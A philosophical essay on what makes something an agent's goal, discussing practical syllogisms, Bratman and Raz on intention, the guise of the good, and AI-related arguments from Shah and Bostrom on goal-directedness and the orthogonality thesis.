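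If she can't stop checking, somebody else may have to help. Suppose a doctor asks her to stay awake and write down every symptom of insomnia at five-minute intervals, saying he needs the notes for a diagnosis. She is so busy trying to stay awake that she falls asleep. Her sleep was the doctor's end, and he chose a good means to it. If she didn't know the notes were meant to help her sleep, sleep wasn't her end in taking them, though it may have been her end in going to see him.

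Elster doubts that indirect means can achieve every by-product. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to behave as if they already believed, by taking holy water and having masses said, until belief came. Elster points out that someone who follows this advice probably also has to forget why he started. If he remembers that he acquired his belief for its rewards, he has a reason to doubt it. Spontaneity may have a similar but milder requirement, since the man need only stop thinking about his plan while he is talking.

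Suppose a man joins an improvisation class to become more spontaneous. He does badly for two weeks, and in the third he makes a joke before he has time to consider whether it is good. Spontaneity was his goal in joining the class, and an observer could write out the syllogism behind that choice. But it wasn't his goal in making the joke, because if it had been, he probably wouldn't have made it.

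## Does the end rule anything out?

An end has to make some ways of acting unsuitable. If everything an agent could do would achieve a state equally well, wanting that state can't explain why the agent does one thing rather than another. This is easy to check when we know the end and the options, but harder when the observer may invent the end after seeing the behaviour, or when the agent can drop the end as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

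### Three steps along a street

Suppose a walker takes three steps along a street, each to the left or to the right. Nothing he sees on the way can affect his choices, so his policy is just a sequence of three steps, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences. We can measure how much an end rules out as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of all sequences to those that achieve the end. An end that excludes half the sequences then imposes a constraint of one bit.

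| Claimed end | Sequences that achieve it | Excluded | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| End three steps to the right | RRR | 7 | log₂(8/1) = 3 bits |
| End one step to the right | RRL, RLR, LRR | 5 | log₂(8/3) ≈ 1.4 bits |
| End somewhere | all eight | 0 | log₂(8/8) = 0 bits |
| End an odd number of steps from the start | all eight | 0 | log₂(8/8) = 0 bits |

The number of bits shows how narrow an end is, not how much the walker cares about it.

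We can't tell whether an end is trivial without knowing the agent's options, or at least what the agent takes them to be. If the walker takes three steps, each to the left or right, he always ends an odd number of steps from the start. The goal "end an odd number of steps from the start" therefore excludes nothing, though this is less obvious than with "end somewhere". If he could also stand still, it would exclude some sequences. If the walker knows that he will end an odd distance away whatever he does, this end also fails the condition on probabilities, since its probability is 1 for every action.

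An end that excludes more sequences isn't always better. "End two steps to the right" excludes all eight, so a walker who knows that none of them finishes there can't use that end to choose between them.

A goal can rule out actions even when nothing currently threatens it. A mother wants her child to be safe, and this evening he will be safe whether she reads, cooks or goes to bed. But her policy also covers what she would do if the smoke alarm went off, and in that case her goal rules out continuing to read.

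A goal must be distinguishable from some other states of the world, but not from all of them. If an agent couldn't tell its goal from any other state, it would have no reason to act, because it might as well have succeeded already. That doesn't require the goal to settle every detail. The walker's end doesn't distinguish between RRL and LRR, and a woman who wants a Jersey cow may not care what the cow is called or what the weather is like in Peru.

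### An end for any behaviour

An observer who may choose any end can always find one that fits the behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, shows this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, which responds to an argument about very intelligent machines. Certain theorems imply that an agent with inconsistent preferences can end up with a strategy that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. A machine much cleverer than we are would presumably avoid such strategies, at least as far as we could tell, so we should expect it to look as if it maximises expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Some people conclude that it would have a goal and pursue it relentlessly.

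Shah accepts that it would look like a maximiser, but denies that this tells us anything about goals. Take any policy at all. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* a possible action. Then define a utility function as follows:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every moment, and an agent that departs from it gets less. So every agent perfectly maximises some utility function. If the walker goes left, right, left, his function gives one point for each step that matches this sequence. He scores 3, and any other route would score at most 2.

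Shah describes a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of instructions. Each maximises a function of this kind, but none seems to be trying to achieve anything. In his view, the robot could even be intelligent, since it might predict the future accurately and know how to change it without any of this knowledge affecting what it did. It would then know about means but have no end to use them for.

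Shah's function for left, right, left excludes seven of the eight sequences, more than "end one step to the right" does, so it is not trivial in the way that "end somewhere" is. But because we could have constructed such a function for any of the eight, the claim that the walker maximises *some* function excludes nothing. An observer who writes down the matching function after watching him walk has only recorded the route again.

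We can't solve this problem by requiring ends to be results rather than actions. A dancer may want to step left, right, left because those are the steps of the dance. This is a real end, and there are means to it, such as counting under her breath or practising in front of a mirror. But the agent can't use Shah's function to guide its actions, because to learn from it that going left would score a point, the agent would already have to know that it will go left.

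Shah mentions two narrower classes of utility function. Functions in one class depend only on the state of the world at a given time, not on the whole history. Suppose a man keeps walking back and forth between a park and a shop, and each walk takes some effort, *c*. If he cares only about where he ends up and how much effort it takes, the park must be worth at least *c* more to him than the shop, and the shop at least *c* more than the park. This is impossible if *c* is greater than zero, so functions of this kind can't fit all behavior.

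The restriction also excludes some real goals. The man may want a change of scene, and whether he gets one depends on where he was before. Someone who wants to win a game honestly cares about more than the final position. Shah himself says that functions of this kind can't capture everything we are interested in.

The other class contains functions that are written down explicitly in the agent. Shah expects an agent that maximises such a function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple to be written down. Simplicity does help an observer. Suppose the walker repeats his three steps on ten mornings and always ends one step to the right, though by different routes. If he chose each step by tossing a fair coin, the chance of ending there all ten times would be (3/8)¹⁰, or about 1 in 18,000. A function that lists all his steps now needs thirty entries,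 but the claim that he wants to end one step to the right is as short as it was on the first morning.

But simplicity isn't enough, because "always twitch" is simpler than most goals. We also have to ask what the agent would do if its usual behaviour stopped being a good way to achieve the proposed end. Suppose the robot can twitch a thousand times before its battery runs out, and that it could recharge in the time it takes to twitch ten times. A robot whose goal was to twitch as often as possible would stop to recharge. If it knows about the charger and keeps twitching until the battery is flat, we can reject that goal. The end "twitch now, whatever happens later" would still fit, but it lies at no distance from the action, so a practical syllogism that started from it would explain nothing. (The formal measures of goal-directedness that researchers have proposed for artificial agents are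 attempts to make comparisons like these precise.)

### Aiming at two targets

The ends discussed so far rule out actions. If Bratman is right that a settled intention screens out incompatible options, it also rules out other intentions. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that intentions shape further reasoning. If I intend to be in Leeds on Friday, I have to work out how to get there. I can also dismiss lunch in Paris that day without weighing it against Leeds, unless I have some reason to reconsider.

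Desires don't screen out options in this way. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives the example of wanting to play basketball today and also wanting to finish a paper, while knowing that he can't do both. Having both desires isn't irrational, but intending to do both would be. He thinks this is because we form intentions largely to coordinate what we do over time and with other people, and a plan can't serve that purpose well if the agent believes it is impossible to carry out. He therefore proposes that an agent's intentions should be strongly consistent, meaning that it should be possible to carry them all out together if the agent's beliefs are true.

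Bratman's best-known example suggests that a goal need not rule out its rivals. It concerns video games in which the player guides a missile into a target, and he develops it in three stages.

1. Bratman plays one game. It is difficult and he doubts that he will succeed, but he is skilled, and he hits the target in just the way he was trying to. He hits it intentionally.
2. He is ambidextrous, so he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally.
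3. He now knows that the games are linked. If both targets are about to be hit at the same moment, the machines shut down, so he can't hit both. There is a reward for hitting either one. He again plays both games and hits target 1.

In the third game his strategy is sensible. Suppose he would have a 0.30 chance of hitting the target if he played only one game, and a 0.25 chance of hitting each target if he played both. Since he can't hit both targets, playing both games gives him a 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 chance of getting the reward.

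Bratman uses the example against what he calls the Simple View, which holds that anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do it. The player hits target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intends to hit it. He is trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he must intend to hit that as well. But he knows he can't hit both, so these intentions are inconsistent and he would be irrational to have them. The player isn't being irrational, so Bratman concludes that he intends to hit neither target. He may intend only to *try* to hit each.

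A defender of the Simple View could answer that the player intends only to hit one of the two targets, and that this is all he does intentionally. Bratman agrees that this would be right in some similar cases. If the player had one gun and could only shoot in the general direction of two targets close together, he wouldn't intentionally hit the particular target he happened to hit. But in the linked games he watches each target separately and adjusts his aim to it, and he stops trying to hit target 1 because he sees that he has hit that very target.

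Hugh McCann replied, in papers published in 1986 and 1991, that the player does intend to hit each target. On his view, to intend something is to have it as a settled objective, and the player has settled on hitting each target. In his book, Bratman instead calls the state that guides each hand a guiding desire. McCann thought this achieved nothing, because if it is irrational to intend two things one knows to be incompatible, it should be equally irrational to make both of them one's objectives. He concluded that if the player's strategy is reasonable, it can be reasonable to have inconsistent intentions.

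Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, suggests a requirement that people on McCann's side could accept. It forbids me to intend one thing while also intending another if I believe that *intending* the second would prevent the first. In the linked games, the player isn't a good enough shot to believe that intending to hit target 2 would make him hit it, so he may pursue both. But suppose target 1 were so easy that he was sure to hit it if he intended to. He would then know that intending to hit target 1 would make him miss target 2, and it would be strange for him to intend to hit target 2 as well.

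We can judge whether the player has a goal without deciding whether his state is an intention. The state guides his left hand toward hitting target 1, and it rules out shutting his eyes, steering the missile at the wall, or letting go of the controls. This is enough to pass the test, even though it doesn't rule out trying to hit target 2. Only a goal that the agent has built into a plan rules out rival goals. If he had promised a friend to hit target 1 and she had bet money on it, playing the second game would be harder to defend, since it lowers his chance of hitting target 1 from 0.30 to 0.25.

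The case also shows that an observer who sees someone pursue two incompatible things shouldn't conclude from this that at least one of them isn't a real goal. A student may apply for two jobs, for example, knowing she can take only one. But the observer should look for the further end that makes it sensible to pursue both, which is having a job for the student and the reward for the player.

### Keeping an end long enough

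An end may rule out nothing at first. If the walker wants to end one step to the right, he can start in either direction. After a step to the left he has to go right twice, and after a step to the right he has to take one step each way. The end constrains what he does only if he keeps it after his first step, because if he dropped it then, it would exclude none of the eight sequences.

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave an exact account of lasting ends in "Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (1990). An agent has what they call a persistent goal that *p* if three conditions hold:

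- the agent believes that *p* is not true now;
- the agent has the goal that *p* be true later;
- the agent will not give up this goal before coming to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

A woman with a persistent goal of owning a Jersey cow would keep looking until she believed that she had one or that she never would. But people also drop ends for other reasons. If she wanted the cow only to sell its milk to a neighbour's dairy, she would stop looking when the dairy closed, although she could still buy a cow. Cohen and Levesque therefore added a version in which the agent may also give up the goal if she stops believing some further proposition, such as that the dairy is open.

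Persistence doesn't by itself exclude trivial ends. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent's goals are whatever is true in all the futures it has chosen, and it can choose only from futures it believes are possible. So if a man is sure at midnight that the sun will rise, sunrise is one of his goals. It is also a persistent goal, because he believes the sun isn't up yet and will keep expecting it to rise until it does. But he does nothing for the sake of the sunrise, and this supposed goal wouldn't rule out anything he could do that night.

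Persistence would also be too strict as a requirement on all goals. A man reaches for a biscuit, the phone rings, and he forgets the biscuit. He never came to believe that he had it or couldn't get it, but getting it was his goal while he was reaching. A goal needs to last only long enough to affect the choices that would achieve it, which is about a second for the biscuit and several years for a medical degree.

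An agent who pursues an end for several years will often be tempted to reconsider it. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that it is rational for prior intentions to resist reconsideration, at least for agents like us, who have limited time and attention and need to coordinate. Often we leave a plan alone out of habit rather than by decision. A medical student who asked herself every morning whether to become a lawyer instead would have little time to study. Bratman also wants to avoid defending rule-worship, which here would mean sticking to a plan just because it is the plan. A good habit would keep the student from reconsidering after a dull lecture, but would let her reconsider if she discovered that she can't stand the sight of blood.

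Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this stability. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, points out that the standard examples of rational requirements concern attitudes held at the same time, and asks whether there are any real requirements across time. John Broome thinks we can do without them. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, reports that Broome uses pressures that apply at each single moment to explain how intentions settle what we will do. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, would give intentions a much smaller part in the theory of rationality and return the main one to actions. An observer can leave this question open, because it is enough that the end in fact lasted and affected what the agent did, whether or not dropping it would have been irrational.

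### Taking the means or dropping the end

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines a woman who says she has resolved to buy a certain car. She knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but says she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car is worth buying. An obvious explanation is that her end gives her a reason to make an offer, and she is ignoring that reason.

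Raz rejects this explanation. If ends gave us reasons, a would-be murderer could give himself a reason to buy poison just by making it his goal to kill someone. White gives another example in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*. Suppose he decides, for no good reason, to tear up the square tiles in his bathroom, rotate each by 90 degrees and stick them down again. If this decision gave him a reason to take each step, he would have created reasons to do a pointless job just by deciding to do it, a problem philosophers call bootstrapping.

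Raz thinks that our reasons to take the means to an end come from the end's value, and that we have them whether or not the end is ours. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career but has a two-year-old to look after. She has a reason to feed the child, and so a reason to buy food, even though feeding the child isn't one of her ends. An observer therefore can't infer someone's goals from what she has reason to do.

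White agrees that intending an end doesn't create reasons, but he argues that the value of the end isn't enough either. In his example, he has a free afternoon and could either visit his friend Gilly, who lives north of the river, or see a Van Gogh exhibition to the south, both of which would be worth doing. But if he is going to the exhibition, nothing favours crossing the river to the north. White proposes that we have a reason to cross the river *for the sake of* visiting Gilly, not a reason to cross it considered on its own. This fits the practical-syllogism test well, because visiting Gilly is a possible and worthwhile end but doesn't rule out any way of spending the afternoon unless White adopts it.

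We still need to explain what is wrong with the woman who won't make an offer. Broome and R. Jay Wallace hold that rationality governs combinations of attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls this the wide-scope view. On this view, if I intend an end and believe that I will achieve it only if I intend a certain means, I am required to intend the means, give up the belief or give up the end. A ruler who thinks he can stay in power only by killing his rival can therefore satisfy the requirement by deciding not to stay in power.

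The belief has to be about *intending* the means. In an example of Broome's that Núñez quotes, I intend to fly to Venice tomorrow, which requires waking at six. But my neighbour's donkey wakes me at six every morning, so I don't need to intend to wake then.

The wide-scope requirement rules out very little. There are eight combinations of whether I intend the end, whether I believe that intending the means is necessary, and whether I intend the means. The requirement excludes only the one in which I intend the end and have the belief but don't intend the means. By the measure used for the walker, this is a constraint of log₂(8/7), or about 0.2 bits. But if I keep both the end and the belief, only two combinations are left, and the requirement excludes one of them, which is a constraint of one bit. So the more willing an agent is to drop an end, the less that end constrains its actions. Someone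 who gives up every end as soon as it requires any effort never violates the requirement, but has hardly any goals.

Raz objects that the wide-scope view still allows bootstrapping. If the murderer has a reason either to give up his end or to buy the poison, then he has a reason to buy the poison, because that is one way of doing what he has reason to do. A defender could answer that a reason to do one thing or another isn't always a reason for each. On one common view, if I have a reason to post a letter, I also have a reason to post it or burn it, but this gives me no reason to burn it. Raz anticipates this answer and rejects the view it relies on. He concludes that the woman with the car isn't disobeying a reason, and that her failure shows her capacity to respond to what she sees as reasons isn't working properly, at least on this occasion.

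Finlay, in *Against All Reason*, goes further and calls the norm "a mere phantasm of our confusion". He argues that a real norm must be possible to violate, and that nobody can violate this one because to intend an end is to intend to do whatever is necessary for it. If I intend to avoid stepping on a kitten in the dark and believe I must turn on the light to see it, my intention is directed at turning on the light. It isn't directed at startling the fish, even if I know the light will startle them, because startling them isn't how I will see the kitten. So if I don't intend to turn on the light, I have stopped intending the end or stopped believing the light is necessary.

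Raz can therefore say that buying the car is still the woman's end and that she is being irrational about it, while Finlay has to say that she doesn't intend to buy it. I think Finlay's description is better here. The woman isn't distracted or afraid, and she calmly rules out ever doing the one thing that would get her the car, so the only evidence that buying it is her end is that she says it is.

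Cases of giving in to temptation are less clear. Finlay considers a smoker who has resolved to quit and then lights a cigarette. If his end is to quit eventually, he hasn't refused a necessary means, because he could still stop tomorrow. If he resolved never to smoke again, Finlay can't conceive of him lighting up while he still has that intention. Finlay thinks he must have abandoned it, perhaps replacing it with a resolution to make this cigarette his last.

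This may be right about the minute in which he lights the cigarette. But suppose that over a year he buys nicotine patches, avoids the pub, lapses eleven times, and throws away the rest of the packet each time. On Finlay's account, he has abandoned his resolution never to smoke again, and replaced it, eleven times. A single goal of giving up smoking would explain the patches, his avoiding the pub and the discarded packets, leaving only the lapses to explain.

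## Must the end look good to the agent?

An end can be possible, have known means and rule out most of what an agent could do, and still seem pointless to everyone, including the agent. Anscombe and many other philosophers deny that anyone could pursue such an end for a reason. On their view, called the guise of the good, whatever we want or intentionally do seems good to us in some way.

*The Guise of the Good*, a survey of the debate, explains that "good" stands in for more specific descriptions, such as pleasant, useful, beautiful, morally right or the lesser evil. The agent can be mistaken. If I use eye drops to rest my eyes, I see some good in doing so even if I have picked up the wrong bottle and the drops sting. The end also doesn't have to seem good overall. Someone can take a third slice of cake while thinking she shouldn't, as long as she thinks it will taste nice.

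### The saucer of mud

Suppose a man says he wants a saucer of mud. We ask what for, and he answers that he doesn't want it for anything. Anscombe thinks we then no longer understand his claim to want it. We would understand him if he said that mud is good for his skin, or that its smell reminds him of the river where he grew up.

She calls such an answer a desirability characterisation. It shows what the agent finds desirable about the thing he wants, and it brings the question "What for?" to an end. In *Desirability Characterisations*, Gosling imagines asking a farmer why he wants to go to market. He wants to buy a Jersey cow, because any farm like his could do with one. We may not know why such a farm could do with a Jersey, but it would be absurd to ask what good it is to have something he could do with.

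A desirability characterisation doesn't force anyone to want the thing, and other considerations may weigh against it. In another of Gosling's examples, a diner thinks lobster is tasty but indigestible, and orders it because it is tasty. His worry about digestion explains only why he has two tablets beside his plate.

A desirability characterisation also does not show that the agent is right to want the thing. Anscombe gives the example of someone who says it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. Once he has said this, we know what he thinks is good about doing so, and asking "What for?" again is pointless, but we can still attack his reasoning. Frey (2017), in *Action, Knowledge, and Human Goodness*, notes that Anscombe chose wicked examples on purpose, because readers who approved of an action might think their approval had something to do with what makes the reasoning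 practical.

However, *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes Anscombe's remark that the good the agent sees in the thing "must really be one of the many forms of good", even if the thing doesn't have it. So a man who wants mud because he thinks it is good for his skin meets this requirement even if he is wrong about the mud. But if he says only that mud is wet, he still has to tell us what is good about that.

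### When the questions stop

A familiar good can make a want intelligible without being the end the agent reasoned from. This is true even of health, which seems to leave nothing further to ask about why someone wants something. Gosling describes a man who is shopping for a lobster because he enjoys his food. A friend persuades him that only healthy food is really enjoyable, so he asks for a nut cutlet instead and says he wants it because it is healthy. An observer who asked nothing further would take him for a hypochondriac, but he wants health for the sake of pleasure.

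Gosling also describes a tourist who is looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. If asked what is good about breakfast, he may say that it keeps him going through the morning. He believes this, but he had never thought about it before, so keeping himself going wasn't his aim. He just always has breakfast. Yet he has clearly reasoned from an end to a means, since he is searching a strange town for somewhere to eat.

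If every good feature of breakfast counted, whether or not the agent had thought of it, too many things would be goals. Suppose someone reaches for a spot on a wall just to see whether he can, and gets a pleasant tingle he didn't expect. The tingle is good, but he didn't reach for the spot to get it.

Gosling points out that people can ask "What's the good of that?" for different reasons. If a chess beginner moves her knight to threaten the queen, her teacher may ask what good that will do. He already knows what she was trying to do, and wants to find out whether she has a strategy. If she has no answer, she is playing badly, but threatening the queen was still her goal.

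The same goes for breakfast. The tourist's lack of an answer shows that he has never examined his habit, but the man with the mud has considered the question and insists that having the mud is not good in any way. A plausible goodness condition should exclude only people like him, not everyone who is slow to explain an ordinary want.

Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, thinks the condition shouldn't exclude even the man who wants a saucer of mud. "I want a fish" means one thing in a restaurant and another on a riverbank, and we can tell which because we know what people usually do with fish. We have no such knowledge about saucers of mud, but if the man says he wants somebody to bring him one and place it in his hands, we know exactly what he wants. We may conclude that he is weird, but we can do so only because we understand what he wants.

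Lenman distinguishes not knowing *what* someone wants from not knowing *why* anyone would want it. He takes Anscombe to be claiming that the man's words are literally nonsense, but she may need only the milder claim that we can't understand him. Earlier in *Intention*, she says that people can often explain an action by saying they did it "for no particular reason", but that this answer sometimes makes no sense, by which she means that we can't understand the person who gives it.

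If the man offers £50 for the mud and sends back a saucer of sand, an observer can be fairly sure that he is trying to get mud. This behavior doesn't show whether he has a reason to want it.

### Quinn's radios

Warren Quinn raised this question in "Putting Rationality in its Place" (1993). He imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, doesn't mind if the radio isn't tuned to a station, and sees nothing good in its being on.

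By the earlier questions, he has a goal, because a radio can be on, he knows how to turn it on, and the end rules out leaving it alone. If he would also plug in an unplugged radio, and go out to buy batteries for one that had none, he is quite unlike the robot that keeps twitching until its battery runs out.

Quinn argued against the view that to want something is just to be disposed to bring it about, and that such a disposition gives a person some reason to act. On that view, a man disposed to turn on radios has some reason to do so, but Quinn thinks he has none. The disposition explains why the radio in the kitchen is on, as a faulty switch might, but it doesn't make turning it on sensible, even from the man's own point of view. Lenman reports that Quinn accepts that desires can make a choice rational, but only if they involve some element of evaluation.

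The man's smaller actions are easier to make sense of. If asked why he is buying batteries, he can say he needs them to turn the radio on, which explains the purchase just as the cows at Hereford explain going there. So his behaviour has an order of means and end, though he can say nothing in favour of the end.

Lenman replies that Quinn's example is too small because it considers a single desire unconnected to the rest of a man's life. Such a desire will never look like a reason, but human desires come in large, stable patterns. Lenman describes someone who turns on the radio because he expects to enjoy the music. He wants to do things that bring him pleasure, because he might come to regret a life without it and because people tend not to like joyless company. Turning on the radio now makes sense, even though Lenman has described only the man's desires and his beliefs about how to satisfy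 them. On Lenman's view, things look good to us because we have settled patterns of wanting and liking, not the other way round.

Suppose Quinn's man also saves up for radios, chooses friends who will let him turn theirs on, and gets upset in houses that have none, but still finds nothing good in any of this. On Lenman's view he may be starting to have reasons, while on Quinn's he just has a bigger compulsion. But it is hard to keep imagining that he finds nothing good in it. If someone arranged his whole life around radios, we would probably say that he valued having them on, even if he denied it.

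### Wanting what looks bad

Michael Stocker argued in "Desiring the Bad" (1979) that moods can make what people want differ from what they think good. For example, a man in despair may see that it would be good to phone a friend but have no desire to. A man in a rage may want to do something because it is harmful.

The man in despair is a problem only for philosophers, such as Tenenbaum, who think that we want everything that seems good to us. The basic version of the guise of the good claims only that whatever we want seems good to us, and the man in a rage is a problem for that version too.

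In 1992, David Velleman used a more extreme case, Milton's Satan, who seems to pursue evil because it is evil. Anscombe had said that even Satan sees some good in what he does, namely the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. Velleman complained that this would make for "a rather sappy Satan", who loves the good like everyone else. Velleman thinks wanting something involves regarding it as attainable, but not as good.

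An observer can always credit a perverse agent with aiming at some good, just as an observer can find an end for any behaviour, but sometimes we can test whether the agent was really aiming at that good. Suppose a boy scratches a stranger's car and says he did it because it was a rotten thing to do. A follower of Anscombe might say that he really wanted to feel daring. If so, climbing a crane should appeal to him just as much. If the crane doesn't interest him, and he loses interest in the car when he hears that its owner was about to scrap it, then the badness of the act does seem to be what attracts him.

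Raz says the perverse agent is drawn to being contrary and isn't acting for a reason. He doesn't look for a hidden good in such cases, but he thinks we can still understand the agent's behavior because such an agent deliberately inverts ordinary values. David Sussman thinks perverse agents do act for reasons, but in a way that damages their ability to act at all, since people who reject all justification cut themselves off from the social life that sustains it. Against this, Kieran Setiya raises the possibility of a thriving community of perverse agents.

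Weakness of will is easier to accommodate. A smoker may believe that smoking is bad in every respect, including the pleasure it gives her, and still intentionally light a cigarette. She is a counterexample if seeing something as good means believing that it is good. But perhaps the cigarette only has to *look* good to her, as one of two equal lines in an optical illusion still looks longer after we measure them. This version of the condition is harder to apply, because the main evidence that the cigarette looks good to her may be that she smokes it.

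### Self-knowledge without goodness

Anscombe requires that people know what they are doing without observing themselves, and that they see some good in it. In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), Setiya keeps the first requirement and drops the second. On his account, acting for a reason involves taking that reason to explain what one is doing, which is different from thinking that it justifies the action. If the boy knows that he is scratching the car because it is a rotten thing to do, that is his reason, whether or not he thinks it is a good one. Quinn's man can also act for a reason on this account, since he knows that he is buying batteries to get a radio on.

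Frey argues that the two requirements stand or fall together, because they meet in the practical syllogism. The argument is roughly this.

1. To know what I am doing intentionally, I must know what end I am doing it for. The man at the pump is poisoning the people in the house, and not just moving his arm, because he knows that moving his arm is a step towards poisoning them.
2. If I know my end and how each step serves it, I know the order that a practical syllogism sets out.
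3. The premises of a practical syllogism show what is good about the action.
4. So when I know what I am doing, I also know what good there is supposed to be in doing it.

The first two steps are plausible. When I go upstairs and forget what I went for, I don't know what to do next, and I am no longer carrying out any larger action. But someone who agrees with Setiya can reject the third step. A syllogism shows that buying batteries is useful for getting a radio on, and so in one sense shows what is good about buying them, but it doesn't show that there is anything good about having the radio on.

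The man at the pump can say what is good about his end. The people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating Jews and planning a world war, and he thinks good men may come to power if they die. Frey says we expect a sane adult to be able to connect what he does with some general idea of how to live, and that if he can't, we have grounds to suspect he didn't act fully intentionally. This is true of most adults, but a general expectation doesn't rule out exceptions, and Quinn's man is meant to be one.

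Frey also relies on Anscombe's comparison between wanting and believing, on which I want something only if I take it to be good, just as I believe something only if I take it to be true. Setiya and Velleman would deny that the two are alike in this way, and Frey leaves the defence to others. Without the comparison, Frey's argument shows only that people who know what they are doing know what each step is for.

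### Arbitrary ends in machines

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes ends at least as strange as a saucer of mud. He imagines artificial intelligences whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. According to what he calls the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. (The name compares intelligence and goals to the two axes of a graph, which are at right angles, so that a point can be anywhere on one axis whatever its position on the other.)

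Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to become unintelligent might soon make itself so.

Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it in a way that would rule out certain goals. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning to have his pains on Tuesdays.

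Bostrom asks much less of a goal than Anscombe does. He says that motivations may need to be integrated with an agent's decision-making for the agent to have them. So his thesis requires a goal to guide a system's search for plans and its choice among them, but it doesn't require the system to see anything good in the goal. He also allows for systems so alien that nothing in them clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires.

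Suppose a machine will run for two days. Each day it can make paperclips, make staples or service its own parts. It makes 100 paperclips in a normal day, but 250 on the day after a service. The table shows how many paperclips it will have made by the end.

| First day | Second day: paperclips | Second day: staples | Second day: service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Staples | 100 | 0 | 0 |
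| Service | 250 | 0 | 0 |

The goal of making as many paperclips as possible rules out eight of the nine plans, a constraint of log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. We can calculate this from the machine's options and their results, without knowing whether it sees anything good in paperclips. If it sees nothing good in them, it fails the goodness condition, and we can't understand its conduct as action for a reason in Anscombe's sense. But if it chooses plans by counting paperclips, it will still service its parts on the first day and make 250 paperclips on the second.

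The guise of the good, the view that every agent pursues what seems good to it, may not rule out a very intelligent agent devoted to making paperclips. It would rule this out if such an agent could see what is really good, but Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at planning, which may not include that ability. Bostrom adds that even if beliefs about what is good can motivate an agent, a strong enough desire for something else could override them. And if the view applies only to action for a reason, a machine could make paperclips, and do harm in the process, without its goal seeming good to it.

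A defender of the condition might instead loosen it so that the machine meets it. Small children and some animals seem to want things without having a concept of value. To allow for this, Tenenbaum has suggested that a creature conceives of something as good if it moves in the right way from what first attracts it to what it finally settles on. A machine that ranks plans by the number of paperclips and adopts the best one might then qualify. But Quinn's man might qualify too, if he weighed turning on a radio against other options first, and the condition would no longer identify what Quinn thought the man lacked.

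Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, argues that the condition can't be purely formal in this way and has to limit what people can see in the things they want. On this account, a motive is intelligible if it is the kind we can respond to with attitudes such as resentment or gratitude. The machine may well fail this version of the condition. That would affect whether it makes sense to resent the machine for melting down the car, but not whether the machine will do it.

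An end can even rule out less because the agent sees good in it. Suppose a workshop owner makes paperclips because he thinks offices need them. If he learns that offices have stopped using paper, he will probably stop, just as the woman who wanted a Jersey cow would stop looking once the dairy closed. The same news would give no reason to stop to a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so the machine's goal rules out an option that the owner's leaves open.

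## Is it the agent's own goal?

The paperclip machine is imaginary, so we can stipulate that it chooses its plans by counting paperclips. But an observer of a real agent may see only its behavior, and can nearly always write a practical syllogism that fits that behavior.

| | Thermostat | Young sunflower |
|---|---|---|
| End | the room is at 20°C | the plant faces the sun |
| Premise | running the boiler will warm the room | bending west this afternoon will keep it facing the sun |
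| Action | switching on the boiler | bending west |

For both the boiler and the plant, the end is possible, the premises are true, and the end rules something out, since the boiler could have stayed off and the plant could have stayed upright. But the observer supplied every line of each syllogism except the last. Nothing so far shows that the boiler came on *because* running it would warm the room.

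If someone turns the thermostat's dial down to 15°C, the boiler stays off, so the dial setting has a role a little like that of an end. But suppose an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake. When the room is too cold, the thermostat now turns on the cooling, which makes the room colder, so the cooling never stops. The means-end premise has become false but the thermostat works as before, so the premise was only ever part of the observer's syllogism.

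To show that a goal is the agent's own, we need evidence that the agent's conduct depends on both the end and the means-end premise. Philosophers disagree about what kind of dependence this is.

### Von Wright's runner

In *‘Good’ and ‘Must’*, a 1963 book chapter, von Wright describes a man walking to the station to meet his fiancée's train. He looks at his watch and realises that he will be late unless he runs. There is no taxi, so he starts to run.

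Suppose instead that he clearly sees he has to run but keeps strolling. Von Wright thinks we should then say he has changed his aims, perhaps because he finds running undignified. He may still wish to be on time, and would be glad if a god carried him to the station, but being on time is no longer an end of his action. Like Finlay, von Wright thinks that having an end partly consists in doing what you see it requires, so he treats the connection as a point of logic.

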